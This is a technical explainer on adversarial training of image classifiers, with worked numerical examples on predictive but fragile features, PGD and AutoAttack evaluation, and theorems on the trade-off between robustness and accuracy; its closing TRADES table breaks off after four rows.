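# Do robust classifiers discard useful information? Predictive but fragile features in adversarial training

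## What makes a feature predictive, robust or fragile, and what does robust training optimise?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to keep its answer when someone changes the input slightly. Ordinary networks do badly under such changes. Adversarially trained networks do much better, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. A common explanation is that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can erase or reverse, and that adversarial training steers networks away from them. We need exact definitions to judge this explanation.

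Adversarial training addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found changes that were hard to see in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, a distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial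 Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

### Usefulness, with and without an adversary

Most later work takes its vocabulary from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function f from an input x to a real number. It need not be something a person could name. How furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of a thousand pixel values. After shifting and scaling each feature to have mean zero and variance one, they measure its usefulness as

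$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,],$$

the average, over the data, of the feature times the label. If the two classes are equally common, this is simply the correlation between feature and label. A feature is predictive when the value is above zero. (If it is below zero, −f is predictive.)

Now let an adversary add a change δ to each input, from a set Δ of allowed changes. The usefulness under attack is

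$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big].$$

For every input, the adversary picks the allowed change that moves the feature furthest towards the wrong label, and the average is over these worst cases. A predictive feature is robust if this worst-case average stays above zero, and fragile if an allowed change can remove or reverse the correlation. The papers mostly call a fragile feature a "useful, non-robust feature". The same idea applies with more than two classes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let a feature return one number per class and average the number for the correct class.

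A small example shows how a correlation can change sign. Suppose 100 background pixels are each 0.04 brighter than their average in class +1 and 0.04 darker in class −1, with independent random noise of standard deviation 0.3 added to each. One pixel alone is nearly useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 100 is useful because the signal adds up to 4, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only 3. Across both classes, the sum has a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so dividing it by 5 gives a feature with usefulness 4/5 = 0.8.

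Suppose the adversary can change each pixel by at most 0.06. Darkening all 100 pixels of a class +1 image by that amount lowers the sum by 6 and the feature by 1.2, from 0.8 to −0.4, so the feature is now evidence for the wrong class. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the sum by about 0.6.

By comparison, a single marker pixel might be either 0.5 above or below average and match the label in 85% of images. Its usefulness is somewhat lower, at 0.7, but changing the pixel by 0.06 reduces this by only 0.12.

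| Largest change to any pixel | Usefulness of the faint tint | Usefulness of the marker pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.06 | −0.40 | 0.58 |

The values in each column fall linearly as the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the adversary may make, increases. This is true of linear features in general. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε times a constant. The constant measures how far one unit of budget can move the feature relative to how much the feature varies across the data. It is 20 for the tint and 2 for the marker pixel.

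### Who draws the line

Every predictive linear feature therefore becomes fragile at some budget. The tint becomes fragile at 0.04 and the marker pixel at 0.35. A claim that a feature is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the allowed changes.

A feature's robustness depends on how a change is measured as well as on its size. The example uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each pixel's change separately, so a small change to each of 100 pixels still counts as small. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so small changes to many pixels add up. Under the ℓ2 norm, the constant is 2 for both features, and the tint stays the more useful of the two at every budget.

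People choose the norm and the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose a set of perturbations meant to capture which images look alike to a person. They used the ℓ∞ norm and left richer notions of similarity to later research. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) call the choice of set a "domain specific question" and mention rotations and shifts of the image as alternatives. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe features as fragile under "a human-selected notion of similarity".

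On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Researchers commonly use 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet and 0.3, almost a third of the full range, for the black-and-white digits of MNIST. These budgets are conventions, and results can depend on them. A feature that counts as robust at 8/255 can be fragile at 32/255. When Crawford and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, they had to raise the budget to about 32/255 before the attacks worked mainly by altering predictive features.

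### Three losses

Standard training looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average loss on unmodified data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,].$$

The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The corresponding measure of success is standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. As Ilyas and colleagues stress, any predictive feature can lower the loss, whether it is robust or fragile. In the example above, training would favour the tint over the marker pixel.

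Adversarial training puts the adversary inside the average. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\big].$$

The inner maximum attacks the current network to find a bad perturbation for each image in the batch, and the outer minimum updates the parameters on the perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between these two steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found within the budget. The formula covers only perturbations in Δ, so calling a network "robust" means that it resists the perturbations it was trained against, not necessarily others.

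The other objective in wide use is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

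$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's full list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ; later papers call it β. The second term doesn't use the label, so it penalises the network for changing its output under perturbation whether or not the output was right. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would make this term zero. β therefore controls how much accuracy training may give up to keep outputs stable.

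When Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, standard accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%, which they attributed to the easier task. They then used β = 1 and β = 6. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) both still use β = 6.

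### Searching for the worst perturbation

Both robust objectives contain a maximum that nobody can compute exactly for a large network at reasonable cost. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The search starts at or near the original image, usually at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the loss larger, and moves every pixel a small fixed step α that way. If a pixel has left the allowed range, the search pulls it back to the edge. Then it repeats:

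$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where Π stands for the pulling back. A typical recipe on CIFAR-10, in use in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. All this repetition is why adversarial training has typically taken more than ten times as long as standard training.

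PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but their evidence came only from their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. For instance, multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust when it is not.

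AutoAttack tests robustness with four attacks whose settings are fixed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's decision, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. For 13 of 49 published networks, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure, and one network dropped from 64% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues dropped by three points.

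AutoAttack is still a search, so its robust accuracy figures are also upper estimates. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, a later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. A network that only hides its gradients may still rely on fragile features while scoring as if it had dropped them, so claims about what robust networks ignore are unreliable if they rest on a weak attack.

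### A mixture that the definition lets through

Goh found a flaw in the definition of a fragile feature, which appears when a robust, predictive feature is added to a fragile one unrelated to the label. In the example, the first could be the marker pixel and the second the sum of 100 pixels of pure noise, each again with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scaling both to variance one, adding them and rescaling the result gives a feature with a usefulness of about 0.5, all of it due to the marker. An adversary with a budget of 0.06 can change the noise part enough to lower the usefulness under attack to about −1. Under the formulas, the combination is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part carries no information about the label.

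Ilyas and colleagues concede the point in their paper, but argue that their experiments with relabelled adversarial images rule out such mixtures as the explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the fuller argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*. An attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the resulting images would tie the robust part to the wrong label and fail on new images. That seems right, but it defends the experiments without tightening the definition. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

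### Three separate questions

Discussions of robustness often confuse two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a given set of images contains fragile features that are predictive. Adversarial examples alone don't prove that it does, because some exploit what Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one network that correspond to no predictive pattern in the data. The second is whether accuracy depends on fragile features. It might not, if robust features carry the same information. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) test the first question by training networks on fragile features alone, and the second by discouraging networks from using them.

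*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesises that robust training would remove fragile features because each feature that an attack flips adds to the adversarial loss. But a network could also keep such a feature at a lower weight, or lose robust features along with the fragile ones. Standard accuracy could fall after adversarial training in any of these cases, so a fall alone doesn't show that the missing accuracy came from fragile features.

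## Why would the best robust classifier ignore a predictive feature?

A robust classifier does best to ignore a predictive feature if the adversary can turn that feature into noise. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in a small model where the accuracy of every classifier has a strict limit. The model is a larger version of the tint and the marker pixel. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of d + 1 features:

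$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The feature x₁ matches the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean η in class +1 and −η in class −1. Given the label, all the features are independent.

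With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of x₁ gives the right class 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when noise moves it more than three standard deviations toward the other class. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

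Suppose the adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise in any one feature. It lowers every weak feature by 0.06 in class +1 and raises every one by 0.06 in class −1. This swaps the means, so each class's weak features now have exactly the distribution the other class's had, and the accuracy of the average drops to about 0.1%. The same change moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94 at worst. That doesn't change its sign, so x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

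Adding more weak features to the average would not protect it. For any classifier that adds up weighted features, an adversary with budget ε can shift the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The weights in the average add up to 1, so the attack shifts it by the full 0.06, however many features there are.

### What each point of accuracy costs

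Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine x₁ with the weak features and be both accurate and robust. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an adversary who can change each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points.

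| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof depends on inputs where x₁ indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. In unmodified data, these conflicting inputs make up 5% of the total, and the weak features are right about them. In attacked data, they make up 95%, and x₁ is right. Conflicting inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the classifier cannot tell whether one has been attacked and gives the same answer either way. Any answer to a conflicting input that is wrong on unmodified data is therefore right under attack.

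A classifier with 99% standard accuracy misclassifies 1% of unmodified inputs. Even if all its mistakes fall on conflicting inputs, which make up 5% of unmodified data, it gets only a fifth of those wrong. Under attack, it is then right on a fifth of the conflicting inputs, which now make up 95% of the data, so its accuracy is 19%. Mistakes on the remaining inputs would help it less, since those inputs make up 95% of unmodified data but only 5% of attacked data.

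The argument does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so Theorem 2.1 holds for a neural network of any size, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the result as one about linear classifiers. The bound is tight at the top of the table because the classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy on both measures.

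### Why the weak features get zero weight

Theorem 2.2 compares the two kinds of training for the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum wᵀx. Its loss is max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), which is zero only if wᵀx has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and training adds a penalty on the squared weights. The theorem assumes that p is at most 0.975 and that η is at least 4/√d. For d = 10,000 this means η ≥ 0.04, slightly more than the 0.03 used above.

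Under these conditions, standard training produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss produces a classifier with standard accuracy p and the same robust accuracy at any budget below 1.

Standard training favours the weak features because x₁ is sometimes wrong. The weak features are symmetric, so the best solution gives them all the same weight. Tsipras and colleagues therefore treat them as one combined feature, scaled to have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Relying mainly on x₁ would produce a loss on many of the inputs where x₁ misleads. Putting all the weight on the combined feature brings the average loss below 0.0004, which is lower than the loss of any solution that gives x₁ the larger weight.

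With an adversary, the arithmetic changes sign. The worst perturbation of a linear classifier has a simple form, and substituting it turns the loss into

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a weak feature has a positive weight wᵢ. On average it moves the score towards the correct class by ηwᵢ, and the adversary takes away εwᵢ. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, the net contribution is −0.03wᵢ. A larger weight makes things worse on average, adds noise and increases the penalty, so the best weight is zero. For x₁ the same sum is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 per unit of weight, and training keeps it.

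The net contribution is already zero at ε = η, half the budget that Theorem 2.1 requires. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved this threshold for a wider class of data. The features can follow any distributions, as long as they are independent given the label and each has opposite means in the two classes. At the robust optimum, every feature whose mean is no larger than ε has zero weight.

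Balcan and colleagues treat training as a game between the classifier and the adversary, and look for a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the pair they construct, the adversary shifts each weak feature by exactly its mean, which is less than it could, so that the feature's average is zero in both classes.

This move explains why ignoring the weak features is best for every classifier, linear or not, in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Shifting each weak feature by 0.03 towards the wrong class gives it a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 whatever the label. The 10,000 weak features then contain no information about the label, so the best remaining evidence is x₁, which is right 95% of the time. No classifier can therefore exceed 95% robust accuracy once the budget reaches 0.03, and a classifier that uses only x₁ reaches 95%.

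### Why more data does not help

In this model, no classifier is both accurate and robust, however much training data it has. The Bayes classifier, which is computed from the true distribution and makes the fewest possible errors on unmodified inputs, weights each feature by the strength of its evidence. With the numbers above, x₁ shifts the log-odds between the classes by about 3, while the weak features together shift them by 18 on average, so the weak features almost always determine the prediction. The Bayes classifier is right on 99.95% of unmodified inputs and on about 0.6% of attacked ones.

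Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from the data distribution, not from a shortage of samples. When they trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training even improved standard accuracy, apparently because it worked like extra training data. The benefit faded as the training set grew, and on the full datasets strong adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a similar conflict between robustness and accuracy in transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. Adversarial pretraining could lower their accuracy on unmodified inputs even with infinite data.

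Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier proved a related result about training in *Feature Purification* (2020). For certain two-class data, a two-layer network has almost no robust accuracy after standard training, even with infinitely many examples, while adversarial training makes the same network almost perfectly robust. Standard training on this data therefore fails to find a robust solution even though one exists.

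### Which assumptions carry the result

The loss of accuracy depends on x₁ being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier that read only x₁ would be right on every input, attacked or not, and dropping the weak features would not reduce accuracy. The table above also depends on p. At p = 0.99, for instance, a standard accuracy of 99% is compatible with a robust accuracy of 99%.

The fragility also depends on spreading the evidence across so many features that the signal in each is smaller than the budget. Suppose a single feature, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, replaced all 10,000 weak features. It would hold the same information and give the same 99.9% accuracy. But a change of 0.06 would lower that accuracy only to 99.8%, so a robust classifier would keep the feature.

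Finally, the adversary must be able to move all the weak features at once, which the ℓ∞ norm allows. Under the ℓ2 norm, shifting 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a perturbation of size 6, whereas reversing the sign of x₁ takes a perturbation only slightly larger than 1. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 could therefore reverse the sign of x₁ in every input, while the average of the weak features would still give the right label 97% of the time. On the same data, the weak features would then be more robust than x₁.

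The weight of exactly zero is also specific to this setting. In Kumano's model, the adversary has an ℓ2 budget and both classes are Gaussian. If the features are uncorrelated, the best ordinary classifier gives a feature with mean μ and variance σ² a weight proportional to μ/σ². The best robust classifier gives it a weight proportional to μ/(σ² + τ), where τ grows with the budget. Features with the lowest variance lose the largest share of their weight, but every predictive feature keeps some.

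The best robust classifier also depends on the perturbation budget. Morris and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently regular data, its decision boundary approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the budget shrinks to zero. It is an empirical question whether photographs resemble the model of Tsipras and colleagues closely enough for its conclusions to apply to them.

### How training reaches a robust solution

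These theorems describe the best solution, but training might not find it. Balcan and colleagues found that a simple version of adversarial training can fail in this kind of model. In their version, the adversary computes the worst perturbation for the current classifier, the classifier fits the perturbed data completely, and these two steps repeat.

Suppose the classifier gives a weak feature a positive weight. The adversary shifts the feature past zero, so that it predicts the opposite class in the perturbed data. The classifier learns this reversed pattern and gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then reverses the shift, and the cycle repeats. If there are enough weak features, the weights never converge.

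Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and p = 0.7. Alternating between attacks and training produced a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. When they instead put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the loss, as in the equation above, standard and robust accuracy were both 70%. The problem was milder for a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 and 1, and it largely disappeared when that classifier took only one gradient step between attacks. Adversarial training of neural networks usually takes one small step at a time, so the cycle is probably less of a danger there.

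*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) follows the training of a small neural network step by step to determine which patterns it learns. The images are artificial and made of patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern that identifies the class, and many more contain a weak one. The adversary can erase the weak pattern from a patch or replace it with that of another class, but can only slightly weaken the strong one. Either kind of pattern is enough to classify almost every unmodified image, so robustness need not reduce accuracy here.

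The network has two layers, and each filter is roughly a mixture A·u + B·v, where u is the strong pattern of a class and v is the weak one. Training starts with A and B close to zero. The activation function is cubic near zero, so early in standard training A grows at a rate proportional to A² times the sum of the cubed strengths of the strong patches. B grows at a rate given by the same formula, with B² and the weak patches.

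In Li and Li's simulation, each image had one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The sums are therefore 8 and 15, so B grows faster than A. Once B is large, the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is almost zero and learning nearly stops, so A stays smaller than B. Li and Li proved that standard training on such data ends with almost perfect standard accuracy, but that an adversary can fool the resulting network on almost every image. The adversary can do this without examining the network, by swapping the weak patterns.

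Adversarial training begins in much the same way. The attack in the analysis takes a single gradient step, and while the weights are small, the gradient is also small, so the attack has little effect. B again grows faster. But as the network relies more on the weak pattern, the attack on that pattern gets stronger, until it erases the pattern from the training images. B grows in proportion to a power of what remains of the weak pattern after the attack, so it stops growing once the pattern is gone.

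A continues to grow because the attack can remove only part of the strong pattern. In the simulation, the attack budget was 1.2, more than the strength of a weak patch but only 60% of the strength of a strong one. The network had perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy until about epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when A and robust accuracy both began to rise. Li and Li proved that adversarial training on such data ends with almost perfect robust accuracy, and therefore almost perfect standard accuracy.

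Li and Li also looked for the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each dataset they built two altered versions, one to match the internal representation of a standard network and the other to match that of an adversarially trained one. They then measured accuracy on both versions while training new networks. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the first version, while adversarial training raised accuracy on the second and limited it on the first. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because images that match a standard network contain whatever that network uses, which may include some robust features. The proofs cover only two-layer networks and one-step attacks, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and PGD to future work.

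In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust optimum gives the weak features no weight at all. Li and Li's network instead keeps the fragile pattern in its filters, at a much lower weight than the robust one, because adversarial training stops B from growing but doesn't push it back to zero.

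## When does a robust network keep a less robust but more predictive feature?

Adversarial training accounts only for changes within the budget. If the budget is 0.01, whether a feature fails at 0.02 or 0.9 does not affect robust accuracy. A less robust feature can therefore beat a more robust one if it predicts the label better and fails only at changes larger than the budget. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features lost because the budget of 0.06 was twice their mean, but a smaller budget changes the outcome.

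### The crossover

In the example with 10,000 weak features, an adversary with budget ε lowers the mean of their average from 0.03 to 0.03 − ε and leaves its standard deviation at 0.01. The robust accuracy of the average is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.03-\varepsilon}{0.01}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. At ε = 0.01 this is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature x₁, which is still right 95% of the time. So the average is the better evidence under attack, although x₁ can withstand changes more than thirty times as large.

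The average matches x₁ when it is also right 95% of the time. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, this happens when 0.03 − ε = 0.01645, or ε ≈ 0.0135. With a larger budget, x₁ does better on its own. At ε = 0.02, for example, the average is right only 84.1% of the time.

But a classifier can use both x₁ and the weak features. To find the best combination, suppose that the adversary shifts every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class and leaves x₁ unchanged. The Bayes classifier for the shifted data adds the log-odds from each feature. x₁ contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the class it indicates, and the weak features contribute 2(0.03 − ε) times their sum. No classifier does better against this attack, and because the score rises with every weak feature, no other attack within the budget lowers this classifier's accuracy more. It is therefore the best robust classifier. *Lower Bounds on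 Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses the same kind of argument for Gaussian classes, matching an attack that shifts each class by a constant with a linear classifier that achieves the same value.

At ε = 0.02, the weak features contribute 200 times their average. They overrule x₁ when the average points the other way by more than 2.94/200 = 0.0147. The attacked average has a mean of 0.01, which gives two cases:

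- When x₁ is right (95% of inputs), the classifier fails only if the average is below −0.0147, almost 2.5 standard deviations under its mean. It is right 99.3% of the time.
- When x₁ is wrong (5% of inputs), the classifier needs an average above 0.0147, which occurs 31.8% of the time.

The total is about 96%. On unmodified data the mean is 0.03, so the weak features correct 93.7% of x₁'s mistakes and almost never introduce new ones. Standard accuracy is 99.7%.

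| Budget ε | Weak features alone, attacked | Average needed to overrule x₁ | Best combination, attacked | Best combination, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.005 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 0.007 | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.015 | 93.3% | 0.010 | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 0.015 | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.025 | 69.1% | 0.029 | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | never | 95.0% | 95.0% |

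The best classifier still uses both kinds of evidence at the crossover. Each kind alone gives 95% accuracy there, and combining them gives 98.3% because their errors are independent. The weight on the weak features falls gradually as ε grows and reaches zero only at ε = η = 0.03, the threshold that Balcan and colleagues proved. At the same budget, the average of the weak features changes from a robust feature to a fragile one.

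The last rows of the table also show that the choice of budget can matter a lot. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers standard accuracy by almost five points. But against an attack of 0.06, the classifier designed for 0.02 is right only 6% of the time, while x₁ alone would still be right 95% of the time.

### How Gaussian features lose weight

The same pattern holds for classes that are Gaussian in every feature. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derived the best robust linear classifier for an ℓ∞ adversary. When the features are independent with equal variance, each weight is proportional to the feature's mean after the mean is moved towards zero by ε. Means within ε of zero become zero. For example, three features with means of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.03 have weights in those proportions when ε is 0, and in the proportions 0.4,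 0.1 and 0 when ε is 0.1. The classifier drops the weakest feature and gives the strongest four times the weight of the middle one, up from two and a half times.

For an ℓ2 adversary, by contrast, Dobriban and colleagues found that the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one when the classes are equally common and the noise is the same in every direction, so requiring robustness does not change the weights. Fragile directions appear once some features vary much less than others.

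Ilyas and colleagues studied that case. Their learner fits a Gaussian to each class, with means +μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The learner sets μ and Σ to make the data as probable as possible, then assigns a new input to the class whose Gaussian fits it better. The resulting classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, as in Kumano's model.

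In the robust version, an adversary with an ℓ2 budget moves the data points to make them as improbable as possible under the fit. Their Theorem 2 gives the solution for small budgets. The learned mean is still the true mean, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where Σ_* is the true covariance and I is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction. The number λ falls as the budget grows. (It is unrelated to the λ in TRADES.) With no adversary, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ_*. As the budget grows, the identity matrix makes up more of the result.

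For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first alone would classify 93.3% of inputs correctly and the second 84.1%. On average, the first adds 2.25 to the score of the correct class and the second adds 1.

With a budget of about 0.063 (1/λ = 0.01), the adversary's best attack pushes each point further from its class mean, mostly along the first feature, where a small step makes the point much less probable. The first feature now appears to the learner to have a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.10, while the second feature's barely changes, from 1 to 1.01. Their average contributions become 0.86 and 0.98. The more predictive feature now counts for slightly less than the more robust one, but the classifier still uses it.

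Under this formula every predictive feature keeps some weight, because its learned variance is always finite. Ilyas and colleagues compare robust training to a prior, a preference for certain features that training balances against the data. The theorem assumes a learner that maximises likelihood rather than accuracy, and its proof uses a relaxed adversary whose budget holds only on average across the data, though the effect of this relaxation vanishes in high dimensions. But the classifier that Kumano derived for an ℓ2 adversary also reduces the weight of low-variance features gradually, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on these simplifications.

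Robustness can lower standard accuracy even when every feature keeps its relative weight. Dobriban and colleagues showed this for classes of unequal size. In one of their examples, 20% of inputs belong to the rarer class, the class means lie one standard deviation either side of zero, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The best robust classifier uses the same direction as the Bayes classifier but has a stricter threshold for predicting the rarer class. According to their formulas, this raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4% but lowers standard accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. On unmodified data, the robust classifier correctly identifies 35% of the rarer class, compared with 62% for the Bayes classifier.

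### Mixing clean and adversarial loss

Many training methods also give some weight to performance on unmodified inputs. This can preserve features that purely adversarial training would drop.

In the example, a budget of 0.03 removes the weak features entirely. If the goal is instead the highest average of standard and robust accuracy, the best classifier lets the weak features overrule x₁ when their average has the opposite sign and is larger than about 0.025 in size. This classifier has 98.5% standard accuracy and 94.4% robust accuracy, compared with 95% on both for the classifier that uses only x₁.

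The exchange is so favourable because the attack only brings the weak features' average to around zero. On unmodified inputs where x₁ is wrong, the average passes 0.025 in the right direction about 70% of the time. On attacked inputs where x₁ is right, it passes 0.025 in the wrong direction only about 0.7% of the time. The weak features are therefore still worth following when their average is far from zero.

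This stops working when the budget reaches 0.06 and the adversary can swap the means of the two classes. Strong signals are then as common in attacked data as in unmodified data. A classifier optimized for an equal mix of standard and adversarial accuracy would ignore the weak features. It would use them again only if standard accuracy had more than 95% of the weight.

Tsipras and colleagues tried the half-and-half version on real images, with equal numbers of unmodified and attacked examples in each training batch. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this gave a standard accuracy of 84.7% and a robust accuracy of 37.6%, compared with 79.6% and 41.9% for training on attacked images alone. At 2/255, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on both measures. The gain on one measure was usually close to the loss on the other, so mixing the two kinds of images gave nothing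 like the favorable trade-off in the example.

In the same experiment, accuracy fell as the budget grew. The standard network had an accuracy of 92.2%. Purely adversarial training reduced this to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255.

In TRADES, the weight β plays the role of the mixture. A larger β makes the loss penalise reliance on a fragile feature more heavily. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 for ten values of β, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack. The results for six of those values are below.

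| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
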